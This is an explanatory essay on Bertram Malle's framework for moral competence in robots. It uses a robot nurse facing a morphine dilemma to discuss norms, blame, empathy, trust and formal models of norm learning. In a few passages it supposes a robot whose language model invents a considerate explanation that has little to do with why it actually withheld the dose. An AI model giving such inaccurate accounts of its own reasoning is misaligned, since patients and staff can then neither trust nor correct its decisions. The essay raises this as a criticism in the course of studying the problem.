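# Moral competence in robots: what it would take, and why people distrust cold moral judgement from machines

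## What is moral competence, and why would a robot need it?

Psychologists, roboticists and ethicists study whether a machine that works alongside people can be morally competent, meaning that it can recognise a moral situation, judge it, act acceptably in it and answer for what it did. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has developed an account of what this would take. His recurring example, described in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (Malle, 2015), is a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when nobody can reach the supervising doctor, who would have to approve the dose.

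Malle describes the case in a single sentence, so the reader has to fill in the rest. The robot would first have to notice that the patient is begging for morphine rather than just requesting it, because that is why the situation is hard. It would also need to know when she had her last dose, that another dose requires approval, and whether anyone else in the building can give that approval.

The robot would then have to weigh conflicting norms. Nurses ought to relieve pain, but they ought not to give opioids on their own authority, because too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing. Waiting for the doctor, though, leaves the patient in pain. Her own wishes also matter, but a person in agony may ask for something that will harm her. Malle says that in dilemmas generally, no option satisfies every relevant norm, and people can often justify each option by some norm they accept.

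Finally, the robot would have to explain its decision to the patient. "The doctor has not approved it" is true, but it would be little comfort to someone in pain at three in the morning. The doctor and the family will also want to know what the robot did and which consideration it put first. In a 2014 interview with Brown University, Malle comes close to taking the patient's side when he includes dispensing urgently needed pain medication without the doctor among the difficult decisions a care robot should be able to make. In his later article, he leaves open whether the robot should give the medication, and reasonable nurses might disagree about it too.

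### The basic terms

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a community follow, expect of each other and enforce. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews give the common understanding of norms as rules about which behaviours are appropriate, permissible or obligatory in a given situation. Enforcement separates a norm from a habit. The nurses on a ward may all drink coffee at ten out of habit, but checking a patient's name before an injection is a norm, because they will criticise a colleague who skips it. Some philosophers think norms exist to make people accountable to one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*. Norm sensitivity is the ability to tell which norms apply in a given situation and how much each one matters there.

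Malle distinguishes moral judgements about events from moral judgements about persons. If a patient receives twice the morphine she should have, an observer can see that this is bad without knowing how it happened. Blaming the person who broke the norm requires more information. The observer needs to know whether the nurse caused the overdose or merely failed to stop it, and whether she meant to give that much. If she meant to, people look for her reasons, and a wish to end unbearable pain will count differently from indifference. If she mixed up two vials, people ask instead whether she could and should have prevented the mistake. Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, later divided the field more finely, into evaluations, norm judgements, wrongness judgements and blame. The distinction between judging an event bad and blaming a person still matters most for a machine, because a robot could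 be good at spotting bad events but hopeless at working out who is to blame.

Moral agency is the status of being able to act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible. Philosophers have proposed many conditions for it, including consciousness, free will and even a soul, but Malle thinks several of these raise more questions than they answer. He therefore asks about moral competence instead, meaning the capacities people expect of one another in moral life. He lists five: a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral cognition and affect, decision making and action, and communication, which includes answering for violations. Competence comes in degrees, as it does in children, and a robot may have some of these capacities without the others. A rescue robot may need different ones from a nursing robot.

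This makes the subject much easier to study, because researchers can test for a capacity but not for a soul. But if competence is defined by what people expect, a robot might meet those expectations for bad reasons, such as talking well. The question of responsibility also remains. Malle expects people to blame robots that make their own decisions, and he thinks responsibility might shift fully to such a robot once its choices no longer depend directly on its programmers or operators.

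We also need to distinguish two kinds of empathy. Felt empathy is sharing another's distress or being moved by it. Displayed empathy is words or behaviour that express concern, whether or not anything is felt. The two usually go together in a good human nurse, so there is little reason to separate them in ordinary life. The distinction matters for robots because engineers can already write sympathetic sentences for them to say, but nobody knows how to make a robot feel empathy.

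Trust also has more than one side. Performance trust is confidence that a robot is reliable and capable, and moral trust is confidence that it is sincere, ethical and well-meaning. Malle and his colleague Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire around this division and cut it from 62 items to 32 and then to 16. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the final set, which includes "predictable", "consistent", "skilled" and "meticulous" for performance trust, and "genuine", "candid", "principled" and "has integrity" for moral trust. A patient could rate the robot nurse high on the first group because it has never miscounted a dose, and low on the second because she suspects it does not have her interests at heart. None of the 16 items mentions kindness or compassion, though a later version of the scale adds benevolence. So on the 16-item scale, a finding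 that empathy raises moral trust would not follow simply from how the researchers had defined trust.

The last two terms, utilitarian and rule-based, come from the dilemmas psychologists use in experiments. In one of Malle's, four people will die unless somebody takes an action that saves them but kills a fifth. A utilitarian answer is to act, accepting one harm to prevent a greater one. A rule-based answer is to refuse, because a rule or duty forbids the harm. These labels describe only the answers, so a person can give a utilitarian answer without having heard of utilitarianism. The morphine case fits them loosely. Giving the dose because the pain is worse than the risk looks utilitarian, and withholding it because only a doctor may authorise it looks rule-based, but relieving pain is also a nurse's duty, so there are rules in favour of both choices.

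### Where the research came from

Scholars had been writing about robots and ethics for some time before anyone tried to build moral competence on a large scale. Malle counted 41 academic publications on the topic up to 2004, 88 more between 2005 and 2009, and 179 from 2010 through 2014.

A large attempt to build moral competence into robots began in 2014, when the US Department of Defense, through the Office of Naval Research, awarded a grant to a team from Tufts University, Brown University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale, according to Tufts HRI Lab's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*. Naval Technology put the sum at $7.5 million. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the project, with Malle at Brown and Selmer Bringsjord at Rensselaer as co-investigators. In Rensselaer's *teaching robots right from wrong*, Scheutz roughly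 defined the goal as the ability to learn, reason with, act upon and talk about the laws and conventions on which humans tend to agree. That is a sensible place to start, but people disagree about the hard part of the morphine case.

Under the plan, Malle's laboratory would study how moral competence works in humans, and the computer scientists would try to reproduce it. Tufts HRI Lab describes a stack of reasoning systems. A fast bottom layer would only flag ethically charged situations. The layer above it would combine deduction with analogy, and slower layers on top would use formal logic. Language technology would let the robot present arguments for its decisions to the people around it. Malle disliked the word "algorithm" for any of this. He told Brown University that he expected a distributed network of processes, with no single moral module in the robot any more than in the brain.

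He also described how the team would test a finished prototype, which would need more than correct answers to pass. People would interact with it, and the researchers would find out whether they considered its judgements trustworthy and its explanations convincing, and whether they would put their loved ones in its care.

### The case against amoral robots

Some people find the idea of a moral robot unnerving. Malle responded in the same interview that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical." He gave the example of a robot that looks after your ailing mother but has no notion of politeness, respect or autonomy.

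Education, medicine and the care of old and disabled people lack money and staff, and Malle thinks these fields need help from technology. He argues that a robot in such a job cannot run on a fixed program, because people are too variable. It has to adjust to how each person responds, which means making its own decisions. Some of those decisions will matter morally, even if the robot isn't equipped to recognize this.

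Some machines are already safe. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle grants that an iron that switches itself off has a minimal kind of machine morality, since preventing harm is one of the main things morality does. A locked medicine cabinet has it too. But if the cabinet replaced the robot nurse, it would prevent an overdose and do nothing else for the patient, staying shut however much pain she was in.

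He also thinks the demand is smaller than it sounds. Near-future robots will have particular roles in particular places, so each needs only the norms of its own setting. A robot in a home for the elderly can be ignorant of how to behave in a kindergarten. And the norms it learns should be those of the community it serves, which is the answer people implicitly give about a newborn child. (That settles less than Malle suggests when the community is a hospital whose patients, families and doctors want different things.)

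Malle's argument is strong on what a robot needs once it has a job, but much weaker as a reason to give it that job. A hospital could decline to leave a robot alone with a patient in pain, or could make sure that a second doctor is always on call. Amanda Sharkey, of the computer science department at the University of Sheffield, argues that if robots are to be in situations where their decisions directly affect human well-being or safety, it is only sensible to try to ensure that they decide rightly. That is hard to dispute, but whether robots should be in those situations is a separate question. A shortage of nurses does not settle it, since a society can also train and pay more nurses.

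### Robots near people in 2026

The robot nurse was a thought experiment when Malle described it, but news from August 2026 shows engineers working on parts of such a machine. Robohub reported that month on SceneSmith, a system in which several AI agents create realistic three-dimensional kitchens, hotels and living rooms where robots can simulate everyday chores. It also reported on a summer school at Imperial College London about robots that converse with a whole room of people, and on a seed-sized surgical robot that can cut tissue and release drugs. Engineers also use language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text, to plan and explain what robots do. This is closer to Malle's concerns than chores are, because the nurse must be able to plan and explain. It also makes an old worry more pressing, because a language model can produce a considerate explanation for withholding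 morphine that may have little to do with why the robot withheld it. A robot that gives acceptable moral answers shows moral performance, but it is morally competent only if the right considerations produce those answers.

### Two claims to test

Malle makes two empirical claims about emotion. One is that moral judgement does not require affect. He accepts that feelings often accompany moral judgements, can influence them and probably help people learn norms. But he finds little evidence that a moral judgement requires feelings, and if it does not, then "even an affectless robot could be competent to make moral judgments". He says that settling the question will take more research.

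The other claim is that empathy is needed for trust. In humans, feeling a victim's pain works against selfishness, and Malle thinks designers can leave selfish desires out of a robot, which would make empathy far less important to how it acts. But he writes that people place far more trust in someone who responds with empathy to the plight of others than in someone who assesses the situation coldly, even when the cold assessment is correct. He thinks a robot might earn some of that trust by perceiving pain and speaking about it sympathetically, without feeling it.

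If both claims are true, a robot nurse could make the right decision about the morphine without winning the patient's trust. Malle cites reviews of the research for his view that judgement can do without affect, but he cites no study for his comparison between the empathic person and the cold one. Earlier in the same article, he suggests that people have most confidence in someone's future moral behaviour when it comes from stable character and reasoned choice, both of which a cold but principled robot might have.

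## What are the parts of moral competence in Malle's account?

Malle defines a competence as a capacity to deal adequately with certain tasks, so he begins by asking which tasks are moral. Philosophers from Aristotle onwards have concentrated on doing the right thing. Malle adds that people also judge what others have done, and talk about it by accusing each other, making excuses, apologising and forgiving. All three activities require norms and words to express them, which brings his elements of moral competence to five.

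### What each element requires

A robot with a system of norms represents its community's standards in a form it can use. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz say human norms range from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) through principles (be polite to the elderly) to abstract values such as fairness. They suggest that people would credit a robot with some mastery of norms if it could identify which norms apply where, learn new ones, and reprioritize them to suit the situation.

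A norm is also more than a goal the agent wants to achieve, because it involves other people's expectations and often requires the agent to do something it would rather not do. According to Malle, the best evidence that children grasp norms comes from cases in which they would prefer to break them.

Moral vocabulary includes words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), for violations ("reckless", "thief", "knowingly") and for responses to violations ("reprimand", "forgiveness"). Babies can recognise typical helpful and harmful behaviour without these words, but adults need them to teach and argue about norms. A robot could also treat moral language as a signal to pay attention, since something morally significant is probably happening when people nearby start using it.

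Moral cognition and affect, as Malle calls this element, covers both judging events and blaming people. The robot first has to pick out the relevant event from everything else happening, and to blame someone, it must then reason about causes, intentions and prevention. The name includes affect because people often feel something when they notice a violation.

Decision making and action require the robot to bring norms into its own planning. Malle and Scheutz list the signs of a reasoned choice: the agent represents the problem, looks for the information it lacks, weighs values and probabilities, and settles on a course it will keep to unless it learns something new. They regard this as ordinary decision making, except that norms guide and limit the choice.

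Communication covers expressing judgements about others and explaining one's own behaviour. To explain itself, a robot needs access to its own reasoning, an accurate memory of it, and the ability to put it in terms people understand. In a footnote, Malle concedes that these requirements apply only to truthful explanations, which he hopes will be the default for social robots.

### How the elements fit together

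Malle and Scheutz tentatively order the elements by what each one presupposes. Judgement, action and communication build on norms and vocabulary. Norms matter most because they make the other activities moral. For a robot, choosing the shortest corridor is a moral decision only if a norm applies to the choice, such as not waking patients.

The list has changed. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) has four components because it treats norms and the language for communicating about them as one. Separating these gives the five elements above. Malle and Scheutz's later handbook chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, keeps all five but sorts them into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgement, action and communication). Affect no longer appears in the name of any element.

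The chapter also gives vocabulary a smaller role. In the earlier articles, a robot needs moral words to represent norms and use them in judgements. In the chapter, it needs them mainly for communication, so it might be able to judge and act without them. This partly answers Schmiljun (2017), who asks in *Robot Morality* why anyone would give a robot millions of ambiguous human words when binary code is more precise. The robot can reason in any suitable code, but it needs human words to talk to the patient.

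None of the publications describing these versions presented a finished machine. In their handbook chapter, Malle and Scheutz called the moral competence of robots at the time rudimentary at best. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) focused only on norms and reported that nobody yet had a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn them.

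### A map of moral criticism

Vocabulary was one element that Malle's laboratory could study directly. Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014), in *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, looked for structure in the words people use to criticise one another. They chose 28 English verbs, including "blame", "scold", "denounce" and "chew out", and put each into a sentence of the form "He scolded her for the bad thing she had done."

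They recruited 300 fluent English speakers online and divided them into ten groups of 30. Each group answered a single question about all 28 verbs. One group rated how intense the man's emotion was, for instance, while others rated how socially acceptable his behaviour was, how bad her offence had been, or how likely the two were to talk about it afterwards. Since nobody answered more than one question, people's private theories about how emotion goes with acceptability could not produce the correlations between the ratings. (In his later article, Malle gives the number of properties as 12, but the original paper lists ten, one for each group.)

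People within a group mostly agreed. They agreed most about acceptability and least about whether the criticism would improve the offender's behaviour, which is hard to guess without knowing what she did. Principal components analysis, which finds a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, showed two main dimensions. The first was intensity, which ran from mild, acceptable criticism that leaves room for conversation to emotional criticism of a severe offence. The second was whether the critic confronted the offender or criticised her privately or behind her back. A third component reflected almost only the question about improvement, and the three together accounted for 78% of the variance.

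These two dimensions give four kinds of criticism. A critic can lash out at someone (intense and to her face), vilify her (intense and behind her back), point the finger at her (mild and to her face) or merely disapprove (mild and private). Many of the verbs fell near the middle and didn't clearly belong to any of the four kinds. The more intense verbs also seemed more like punishing, and the verbs that seemed most like blaming tended to be milder.

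Malle proposed giving a robot a few typical verbs of each kind and letting it treat other verbs as approximations of those. Language models don't need this, since they learn such verbs from their training text. Researchers could still use the map to check whether a machine uses the verbs with the same force as people do. For a hospital, they would need to extend it to cover status, role and relationship, which Voiklis and colleagues did not measure. A patient may well take a reprimand from a robot differently from the same words from her doctor.

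### The robot nurse with one part missing

The morphine case shows what each element contributes, because the robot nurse fails in a different way depending on which one it lacks.

Without norms, the robot would know that the patient wants morphine, that morphine relieves pain and that the field for the doctor's approval is empty. It would have no reason to treat the empty field as more important than the room number. It might give her whatever she asked for, or nothing, but neither would be a moral decision. The other four elements would be useless because the robot would have no norms to judge by, act on or talk about.

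If the robot had norms but no moral vocabulary, it might still act sensibly. But when the patient called it cruel, or said the day nurse had promised her another dose, it would not recognize an accusation or a broken promise. It also could not tell the doctor in the morning that it had broken a rule, or why.

Now suppose the chart shows that she never received her afternoon dose. A robot without moral cognition would have the norm that patients get their scheduled medicine but would not notice that someone had violated it. A robot with only part of this capacity might notice the missed dose but not be able to tell whether the day nurse forgot it or held it back because the patient's breathing was shallow. The difference affects the patient's safety as well as fairness to the nurse. If the nurse forgot, the patient has had less morphine than the doctor intended, but if the nurse held it back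 on purpose, another dose now could be dangerous.

A robot that could judge but not decide would recognise that it is bad to leave the patient in pain and bad to bypass the doctor, but it could not choose between them. Its failure to choose would leave her in pain.

Finally, the robot might decide well but be unable to communicate. It withholds the dose and goes to find another doctor, and the patient sees it leave while she is begging it for help. The staff find out later what it did but not what it was trying to do, so they can't correct its reasoning or learn from it. The decision would be no worse without communication, whereas losing the norms would ruin everything else. This fits the order in which Malle and Scheutz place the elements.

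### Partial competence and moral agency

Malle and Scheutz conclude from the framework that moral competence can be partial. Young children can spot several kinds of norm violation but often have trouble applying the same norms to their own behaviour. According to Malle and Scheutz, people on the autism spectrum can also detect violations, but their everyday behaviour often breaks with convention.

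This is useful for a hospital, which could buy the parts separately. A robot that was good only at detecting missed doses could report them to the staff and leave every decision to people. Malle and Scheutz expect people to trust a robot in monitoring roles like this before they trust it to decide for itself.

They also conclude that moral competence is distinct from moral agency. They complain that the usual definitions of a moral agent mix together the capacity to decide, the mastery of norms, and whatever makes it appropriate for others to judge the agent.

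But ordinary people may not keep competence and agency separate. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and open to blame, if they think it has norms and at least one other element. Even a machine that could recite the hospital's rules in suitable moral language might qualify. Schmiljun goes further and argues that we would have to accept a robot with all five elements as a person. Malle does not accept that, but he thinks it may be unethical to deny increasingly competent robots all moral standing, and that their rights would depend on their role. So he can study competence without first settling questions of agency and status, but those questions will need answers if the research succeeds.

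### Why a robot would not need free will

Some sceptics think that no robot could make a moral decision, because this requires a will that prior causes do not determine. Malle counts Selmer Bringsjord, his co-investigator on the Navy-funded project, among them. Malle replies that ordinary people ask for much less. In his research with Andrew Monroe, most people seemed to understand free will as only the capacity to choose and to act on the choice without much obstruction. A robot that uses its knowledge of the world to pursue its goals already shows that capacity, and people readily blame such a robot when it violates a norm.

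Malle also holds that blame is meant to give the offender reasons not to do the same thing again, so it can regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot can learn from it. If the robot nurse gave too much morphine one night, and the family's criticism changed how it acted the next, the blame would have served its purpose. The robot would need to be able to adjust its choices, but it wouldn't need metaphysical free will.

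This shows that people will blame robots and that doing so might be useful, but not that a robot could deserve blame. Someone who thinks that deserving blame requires free will can accept everything Malle reports about how ordinary people use the term. But Malle is asking what people require of a competent partner, and ordinary usage is the right kind of evidence for that.

A related worry is that a robot built to be moral has no choice about it, and so is not really making moral decisions. Malle answers that nobody could program a robot to act well in every possible future, so it would have to learn, and it could make mistakes out of ignorance and do better next time. Malle also argues that even a well-programmed robot would have to choose in a dilemma like the morphine case, because every option violates some norm.

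### Why an unselfish robot might need less empathy

Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, describe the main challenge for modern morality as bringing selfish goals into line with the community's interests. According to Malle, empathy helps people do this, and so does self-regulation, which lets them hold back selfish desires.

Both would have much less to correct in a robot without such desires. The robot nurse is not tired after a double shift and does not want to sell the morphine. Malle even suggests that goals could replace norms in such a robot. Its goals would have the right content from the start, so it would not need the expectations and fear of enforcement that make people follow norms.

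Malle and Scheutz use a similar argument against LaChat, who had written that a robot capable of moral decisions must be able to feel the pain of others. They think that feeling someone's pain matters because of what it normally leads people to do. If a man feels another person's pain and treats her badly anyway, something has gone wrong. If a robot reduces her pain by carefully considering her situation and her emotional state, few people would insist that it had failed to act morally. (This is their prediction, and they cite no survey for it.)

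The argument is sound as far as it goes, but selfishness is only one source of bad behaviour. The morphine case would be just as hard for a perfectly selfless nurse. Even with no self-interest of its own, the robot could serve that of the hospital it works for, which might instruct it to refuse every unapproved dose for fear of lawsuits. Malle also wants robots to learn norms partly from novels, films and conversations, and they could learn selfishness from these too.

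### Schmiljun's objection

In a 2017 article, Schmiljun compares Malle's account to a vending machine. He thinks Malle supposes that adding all five elements will make a robot morally competent, just as putting in a coin produces a can. This misreads Malle, who does not require all five and thinks that competence comes in degrees.

Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, makes a better version of the objection. He agrees with Malle and Scheutz that robots need moral competence, but he denies that it consists of separate objects that a designer can swap or leave out. He prefers Georg Lind's theory, in which moral orientation and moral competence are two aspects of moral behaviour, roughly as speed and direction are two aspects of a single movement. Moral orientation is the kind of principle a person prefers to act on, from avoiding injury to oneself, through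 respecting the law, to upholding universal justice. Moral competence is the ability to apply such principles consistently and with attention to differences between situations.

Malle could reply that if children can detect violations of norms they can't yet follow, then detecting and acting are separable in at least some minds. He also never treats the elements as independent, since all the others rely on norms. And the two theories are closer than the objection makes them seem. Schmiljun himself compares Lind's moral orientation with Malle's system of norms and thinks the accounts could be merged. He also admits that Lind wrote about human beings, and that nobody has worked out how to turn the six types of orientation into algorithms.

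Still, the objection points to a gap. A robot nurse whose language model makes up a considerate reason for withholding the morphine has norms, words, a decision and an explanation. A list of elements does not exclude this robot unless it also specifies how the elements must be connected. Malle's requirement that a robot have access to its own reasoning would help, but he applies it only to truthful explanations. Lind defines moral competence as resolving conflicts by thinking and discussion instead of violence and deceit, so his definition includes honesty.

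### What people expect and what is right

Schmiljun also asks whose norms the robot should have, and whether engineers would have to evaluate norms country by country. Malle answers that the robot should have the norms of the community it serves, but that is little help if the community expects the wrong things of its members.

This criticism does not count against the account as psychology. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins distinguish the philosophical study of moral psychology, which often takes a normative perspective, from empirical research on how moral judgement works. Malle's account is empirical, and he and Scheutz say explicitly that it does not determine what "true" moral competence is. The problem arises when somebody builds a robot from the account, because the robot will act on those expectations whether they are right or wrong.

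One of Malle's own examples shows the difficulty. Soldiers are often reluctant to report violations by others in their unit, even of human rights, because the unit expects loyalty. By that standard, a robot that reports violations is behaving badly, and Malle predicts that the unit will probably reject it. Yet he thinks the robot should first earn the soldiers' trust and then openly declare that it has an obligation to report. He also wants robots to refuse immoral orders, however much people pressure them. So he must be relying on some standard besides what the people around the robot expect.

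Malle's own account could provide a basis for criticising a group's norms. A military unit belongs to an army, which is subject to law, and to a society with views about how its soldiers should behave. The soldiers themselves probably believe that civilians deserve protection. Since norms range from concrete rules to abstract values, a robot could criticise a rule people follow by appealing to a value they hold.

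This reply works less well the more widely people agree on a bad norm. If the nurses on a ward expected one another to ignore complaints of pain from patients with a history of addiction, a robot that learned its norms there would leave such a patient without morphine and not reconsider. It could do better by appealing to the duty to relieve pain, which the same nurses accept. But if the hospital, the profession and the public all thought this duty counted for less with these patients, the robot could not learn from an account of what people expect that they were mistaken.

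## How can a robot know which norms apply and act on them?

A robot would need a way to learn a ward's norms, good or bad. Nobody gives a new nurse a complete list. She already knows not to eat her lunch on a patient's bed, and she learns the rest by watching, asking and sometimes making mistakes. In his Robohub article, Malle speculates that people know more norms than words in their native language.

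### How people keep so many norms in mind

Malle and Scheutz attribute three properties to human norms. First, contexts activate them. People recognise a context from a bundle of cues, such as the room, the time of day and who is present in what role, and these cues bring the relevant norms to mind together. Second, people constantly update their norms, for example when they move abroad. Third, people rank norms flexibly. Concrete rules serve broader principles and values, and at every level some norms matter more than others, though a new context can change the order. Chatting with a patient may be part of good nursing in the afternoon, but at three in the morning it matters much less than letting other patients sleep.

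Malle and Scheutz based this list on reflection and a small amount of research. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) then reported two experiments by Malle's group. In the first, 100 people recruited online looked at photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path, and had a minute per picture to type everything one is allowed to do there. (Other participants typed what one is not allowed to do, or what one is supposed to do.) For the library, 84% typed "reading" and 68% "studying", but only 32% "being quiet". People also tended to type the most widely shared answers first. Of the seven most common permitted actions for each of eight scenes, 56 in all, only five appeared in more than one scene.

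The second experiment tested recognition. The researchers showed 360 people the same photographs with 14 actions for each, half from the top answers for that scene and half from the top answers for other scenes. People who judged what was permitted accepted 97% of the scene's own actions, in about 1.1 seconds on average, including actions that only a third of the first group had mentioned. They accepted 66% of the actions from other scenes, and only 43% in the library.

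So people recognise far more norms than they can list, and a robot that asked the nurses to write down the ward's norms would miss many of them. But the experiments gave different results on how closely norms are tied to contexts. The actions people listed as permitted barely overlapped between scenes, yet people accepted two thirds of the actions from other scenes when asked to judge them. Hardly anyone who looks at a library thinks of washing their hands, for example, though it isn't forbidden there. The scenes probably differed partly in what came to mind, not just in what people would allow. Sarathy and colleagues also mention that people agreed less about prohibitions and were slower to think of them. It is a pity that they leave prohibitions for a separate investigation, because a hospital would most want its robot to get those right.

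In their 2019 paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues suggest that the norms for a context form a network. Each point is an instruction, and the link between two points is the probability that both come to mind in the same context. Norms that nearly everyone shares sit at the core, with weaker ones around the edge. This network could help a robot work out where it is. Seeing a bed and a drip stand might activate a few norms. The robot would then judge it more likely that it is on a hospital ward, and this would activate the ward's other norms.

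### A norm with a margin of doubt

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, turned part of this into a formal model. They tie each norm to a context and attach an interval of uncertainty:

D<sub>C</sub><sup>[α, β]</sup> A

Here A is an action or state, C is the context, and D is "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permitted". The interval [α, β] lies between 0 and 1. Its lower end, α, is the share of the evidence that supports the norm. Its upper end, β, is 1 minus the share that counts against it. In one of their examples, the obligation to be quiet in a library has the interval [0.9, 1], and the prohibition on talking there has [0.3, 0.6].

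The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that separates ignorance from mixed evidence. If a robot has seen nothing, it assigns the norm the interval [0, 1]. If it has seen a great deal and half of it counts against the norm, the interval is near [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability could be 0.5 in both cases, so it would not show whether the robot needed to keep watching.

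A person or a sign can endorse a norm, contradict it or provide no information. After each observation, the robot mixes its old interval with the interval that the new observation alone would suggest:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × α from the observation

new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × β from the observation

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, and a larger p₂ makes the robot revise its beliefs faster. The full calculation takes more computation because it considers every combination of true and false norms in the context. This lets the model represent connections between norms, such as a ban on yelling and a ban on talking. But 14 norms already have 16,384 combinations, and a ward has many more than 14 norms.

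### A worked example: learning to speak quietly

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the robot nurse starts work on a ward and must learn whether speaking quietly is obligatory there. Its interval begins at [0, 1]. To keep the arithmetic simple, each observation counts as a clear yes (1 for both ends of the interval) or a clear no (0 for both), and the weights are p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2.

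| What the robot observes | Counts as | New interval |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse whispers to a colleague | yes | [0.20, 1.00] |
| A sign asks for quiet | yes | [0.36, 1.00] |
| A visitor talks loudly on his phone | no | [0.29, 0.80] |
| A nurse asks him to lower his voice | yes | [0.43, 0.84] |
| A doctor murmurs at a bedside | yes | [0.54, 0.87] |

The visitor's phone call, for instance, lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.36 to 0.29 (0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0) and the top from 1 to 0.80 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0). After five observations the middle of the interval is about 0.71, so the robot should speak quietly but keep watching.

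The interval shrinks by a fifth at every step, whatever the robot sees, so its width shows only how much evidence the robot has. Which way the evidence points is shown by the interval's position. If half the people on the ward shouted all day, the robot would end up with a very narrow interval but no clear norm.

The robot has also given the visitor as much weight as the nurse, which seems wrong. The model allows different weights for different sources, and if the robot gave the visitor a weight of 0.05, it would end up at [0.58, 0.97]. But somebody would have to tell it that visitors are a worse guide to a ward's norms than nurses. The doctor's murmur is doubtful evidence too, since he may just be tired.

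Sarathy and colleagues tested the model on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom, using the answers from the photograph experiment as observations. One agent always knew which room it was in, and the other was unsure near the door. In the experiment, 42% of the human participants had said that talking was allowed in the library. The first agent ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64], which contains that figure. The second agent counted what it observed near the door towards both rooms, and the extra data gave it a narrower but incorrect interval of [0.57, 0.78].

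Such a robot could be a problem in a hospital. Standing in a doorway, it might combine the noise of the corridor with the norms of the ward and become confident that loud talk is fine. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that an agent could correct itself by comparing its interval with human consensus, but on a real ward that consensus is what the robot is trying to find out.

### When two norms conflict

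Now suppose a patient stops breathing at three in the morning. The only nurse is at the far end of the ward with her back turned. The robot ought to speak quietly, and it ought to alert her at once. Shouting would break the first norm, but rolling silently across the ward to fetch her would take too long to satisfy the second.

The intervals measure how sure the robot is that a norm holds, not how much the norm matters, so they can't determine which norm the robot should follow. The robot has watched people speak quietly for weeks and may never have seen anyone raise an alarm, so it may be surer that it should speak quietly. If it followed that norm instead of raising the alarm, the patient could die.

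For this reason, Malle and colleagues give each norm a second quantity, normative demand. English has terms for different degrees of demand, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in their preliminary research people largely agreed on the order. Demand usually rises with the number of people who comply, but when a norm is dying out, people may keep insisting on it after most of them have stopped following it.

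Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that uses demand to choose between plans. It represents each norm as a statement about what should hold over time and adds up the penalties for violations, which are larger when the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the penalty is 2 points a second for noise and 50 points a second for leaving an emergency unreported. Shouting takes three seconds, so its penalty is 3 × 2 for the noise plus 3 × 50 for the delay, or 156. Rolling across the ward takes twenty seconds, so its penalty is 20 × 50, or 1,000. The robot should shout and then go back to speaking quietly, because the norm against noise still applies and each further second of noise adds to the penalty.

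A designer could avoid the conflict by treating an emergency as a separate context in which the norm of quiet does not apply. The robot would act the same way, but it would not have broken a norm, so it would not owe an explanation to the patients it woke. This is simpler for familiar emergencies, but nobody can write an exception for every situation in advance, so the robot would still need some way to rank norms that clash unexpectedly.

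In the morphine case, what the robot should do depends on the penalties assigned to each action. Suppose leaving the patient in severe pain carries a penalty of 3 points a minute and the doctor will be away for an hour, for a total of 180. The robot should give an unapproved dose if the penalty for doing so is 150, but wait if it is 200. The algorithm gives a clear answer either way, and all the moral disagreement is about how to set the penalties.

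### Getting norms into a robot's plans

*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) works through an example in which someone in a kitchen asks a robot for something to cut a tomato. The robot has a rule, with a confidence range of [0.8, 1], that a sharp-edged object in a kitchen is good for cutting. Its vision system detects the knife's sharp edge with 95% confidence, and its location in a kitchen is certain. Multiplying 0.95 by 1 and by 0.8 gives 0.76, so the robot concludes that it can use the knife, with a confidence range of [0.76, 1].

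Before it carries the knife over, the robot compares its plan with scenes in its memory. Approaching someone from behind with a knife most resembles a scene in which an attacker hits someone with a baseball bat (similarity score 0.4465). Because that scene was a moral violation, the robot changes the plan so that it warns the person first. The new plan most resembles a harmless scene in which somebody carries a hot saucepan through a kitchen and warns the people nearby, so the robot goes ahead.

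This is a neat way to catch a problem that no rule covers, but the margin is alarmingly small. The second most similar scene, in which somebody surprises a friend with flowers, scored 0.4285. If it had scored 0.02 higher, the robot would have walked up silently behind a person with a knife. The example was a proof of concept, and Sarathy and colleagues list computational complexity among the problems still to solve.

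Malle and colleagues raise the same problem for planning in general, where checking every possible action against every norm could quickly overwhelm the computer. In their scheme, a prescription gives the robot a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly it demands action, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal by forbidden means. They suggest that a robot should plan mainly from a short list of things it is supposed to do in its current context, and ask a person about any proposed goal that is not on the list. A robot nurse that asked before doing anything unusual would be slow, but probably safe.

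### Why not just give the robot goals?

If a prescription becomes a goal anyway, leaving out the norm may seem simpler. The robot in the emergency would shout just as promptly if staying quiet and raising the alarm were two goals with different priorities. Malle himself has suggested that goals might replace norms in a robot without selfish desires.

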